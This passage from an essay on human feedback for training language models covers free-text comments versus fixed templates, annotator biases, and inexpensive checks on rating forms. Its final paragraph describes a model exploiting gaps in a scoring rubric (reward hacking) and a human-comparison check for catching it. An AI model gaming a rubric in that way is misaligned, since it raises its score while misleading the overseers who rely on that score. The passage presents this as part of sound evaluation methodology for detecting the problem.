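The experiment involved taste, students and a small sample, so it doesn't show that a physician would judge a reply less well after explaining what is wrong with it. Explaining can also improve a judgment. In the study of reflexive annotating, a worker noticed a discriminatory job requirement only when she had to justify her rating. A sensible precaution is to record the verdict before asking for reasons and to store any later change of mind separately. This precaution is only partial, because annotators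 who expect the question may start looking for reasons early.

### Whose comments count, and who reads them?

Marking passages added little time, but Wang and colleagues at Alibaba say that high-quality critiques written by people are expensive and hard to obtain, and that most existing datasets contain only verdicts. They therefore train a separate model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, which saves money but adds another step that can go wrong.

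Free text also favors people who write easily, whereas a button click takes the same amount of input from everyone. Someone who writes 226 words gives a model far more to work with than someone who writes 4, even if both feel equally strongly. Nvidia required all comments in English, including those on replies in other languages. The participants in the robot study had severe motor impairments but almost perfect scores for communication, so the results may not carry over to people who also have trouble speaking.

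The most serious objection is that a computer still has to turn the words into an update. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that developers often reduce rich feedback to single scores or comparisons before training. Anyone can read a rubric and see that an ambulance is worth 5 points. When a language model selects which of an annotator's remarks matter, that choice is only implicit in its output, and someone has to compare the output with the original comments to find a mistake. The robot's decision trees are an exception, because people can inspect them directly.

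The survey's analysis of Nvidia's data suggests that comments don't always add much. The annotators' choices already contained most of the information needed to predict which reply the majority preferred, partly because those same choices determine the majority preference. The comments did help to predict how strong a preference was, but that may be because annotators stated the strength in the comment, for example by writing "slightly better".

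### Inexpensive checks on a template

A developer can keep a template and still test what it misses by repeating a sample in a second format. Suppose annotators judge 200 pairs with the usual form, then judge them again some weeks later, once with the same form and once with another, which could let them tick every acceptable answer. If their verdicts match 85% of the time on the same form but 70% of the time across forms, the extra 15 points of disagreement probably come from the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment lacked the baseline that repeating the same form provides. At a dollar per judgment, the low end of Lambert's estimate, the 400 extra judgments would cost $400.

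Another check is an optional comment box, placed after the verdict. In a pilot study by CH-Wang and colleagues, three annotators explained their marks on 100 replies in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into 39 common reasons, which became the checkboxes on the final form. A developer could sort comments the same way and, after finding many like "depends when the wedding is", add a checkbox for missing information or rewrite the prompts. The developer should keep the original comments, because the sorting can be wrong. Busy annotators will skip the box, so an empty one doesn't mean that the template captured everything. Showing the box to a random half of the annotators would reveal whether it changes their verdicts, as the jam experiment suggests it might.

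A holistic judgment that the developer never trains on is the check most likely to catch reward hacking. At intervals during training, people who haven't seen the rubric compare the model's new replies with its old ones and say which they would rather receive. If the rubric score keeps rising while people increasingly prefer the old replies, the model is probably exploiting a gap in the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Some pairs should be of similar length, to rule out a preference for longer replies. Repeatedly choosing model versions by these judgments also optimizes for them, so the developer should keep one set of prompts unused until the final version is ready.
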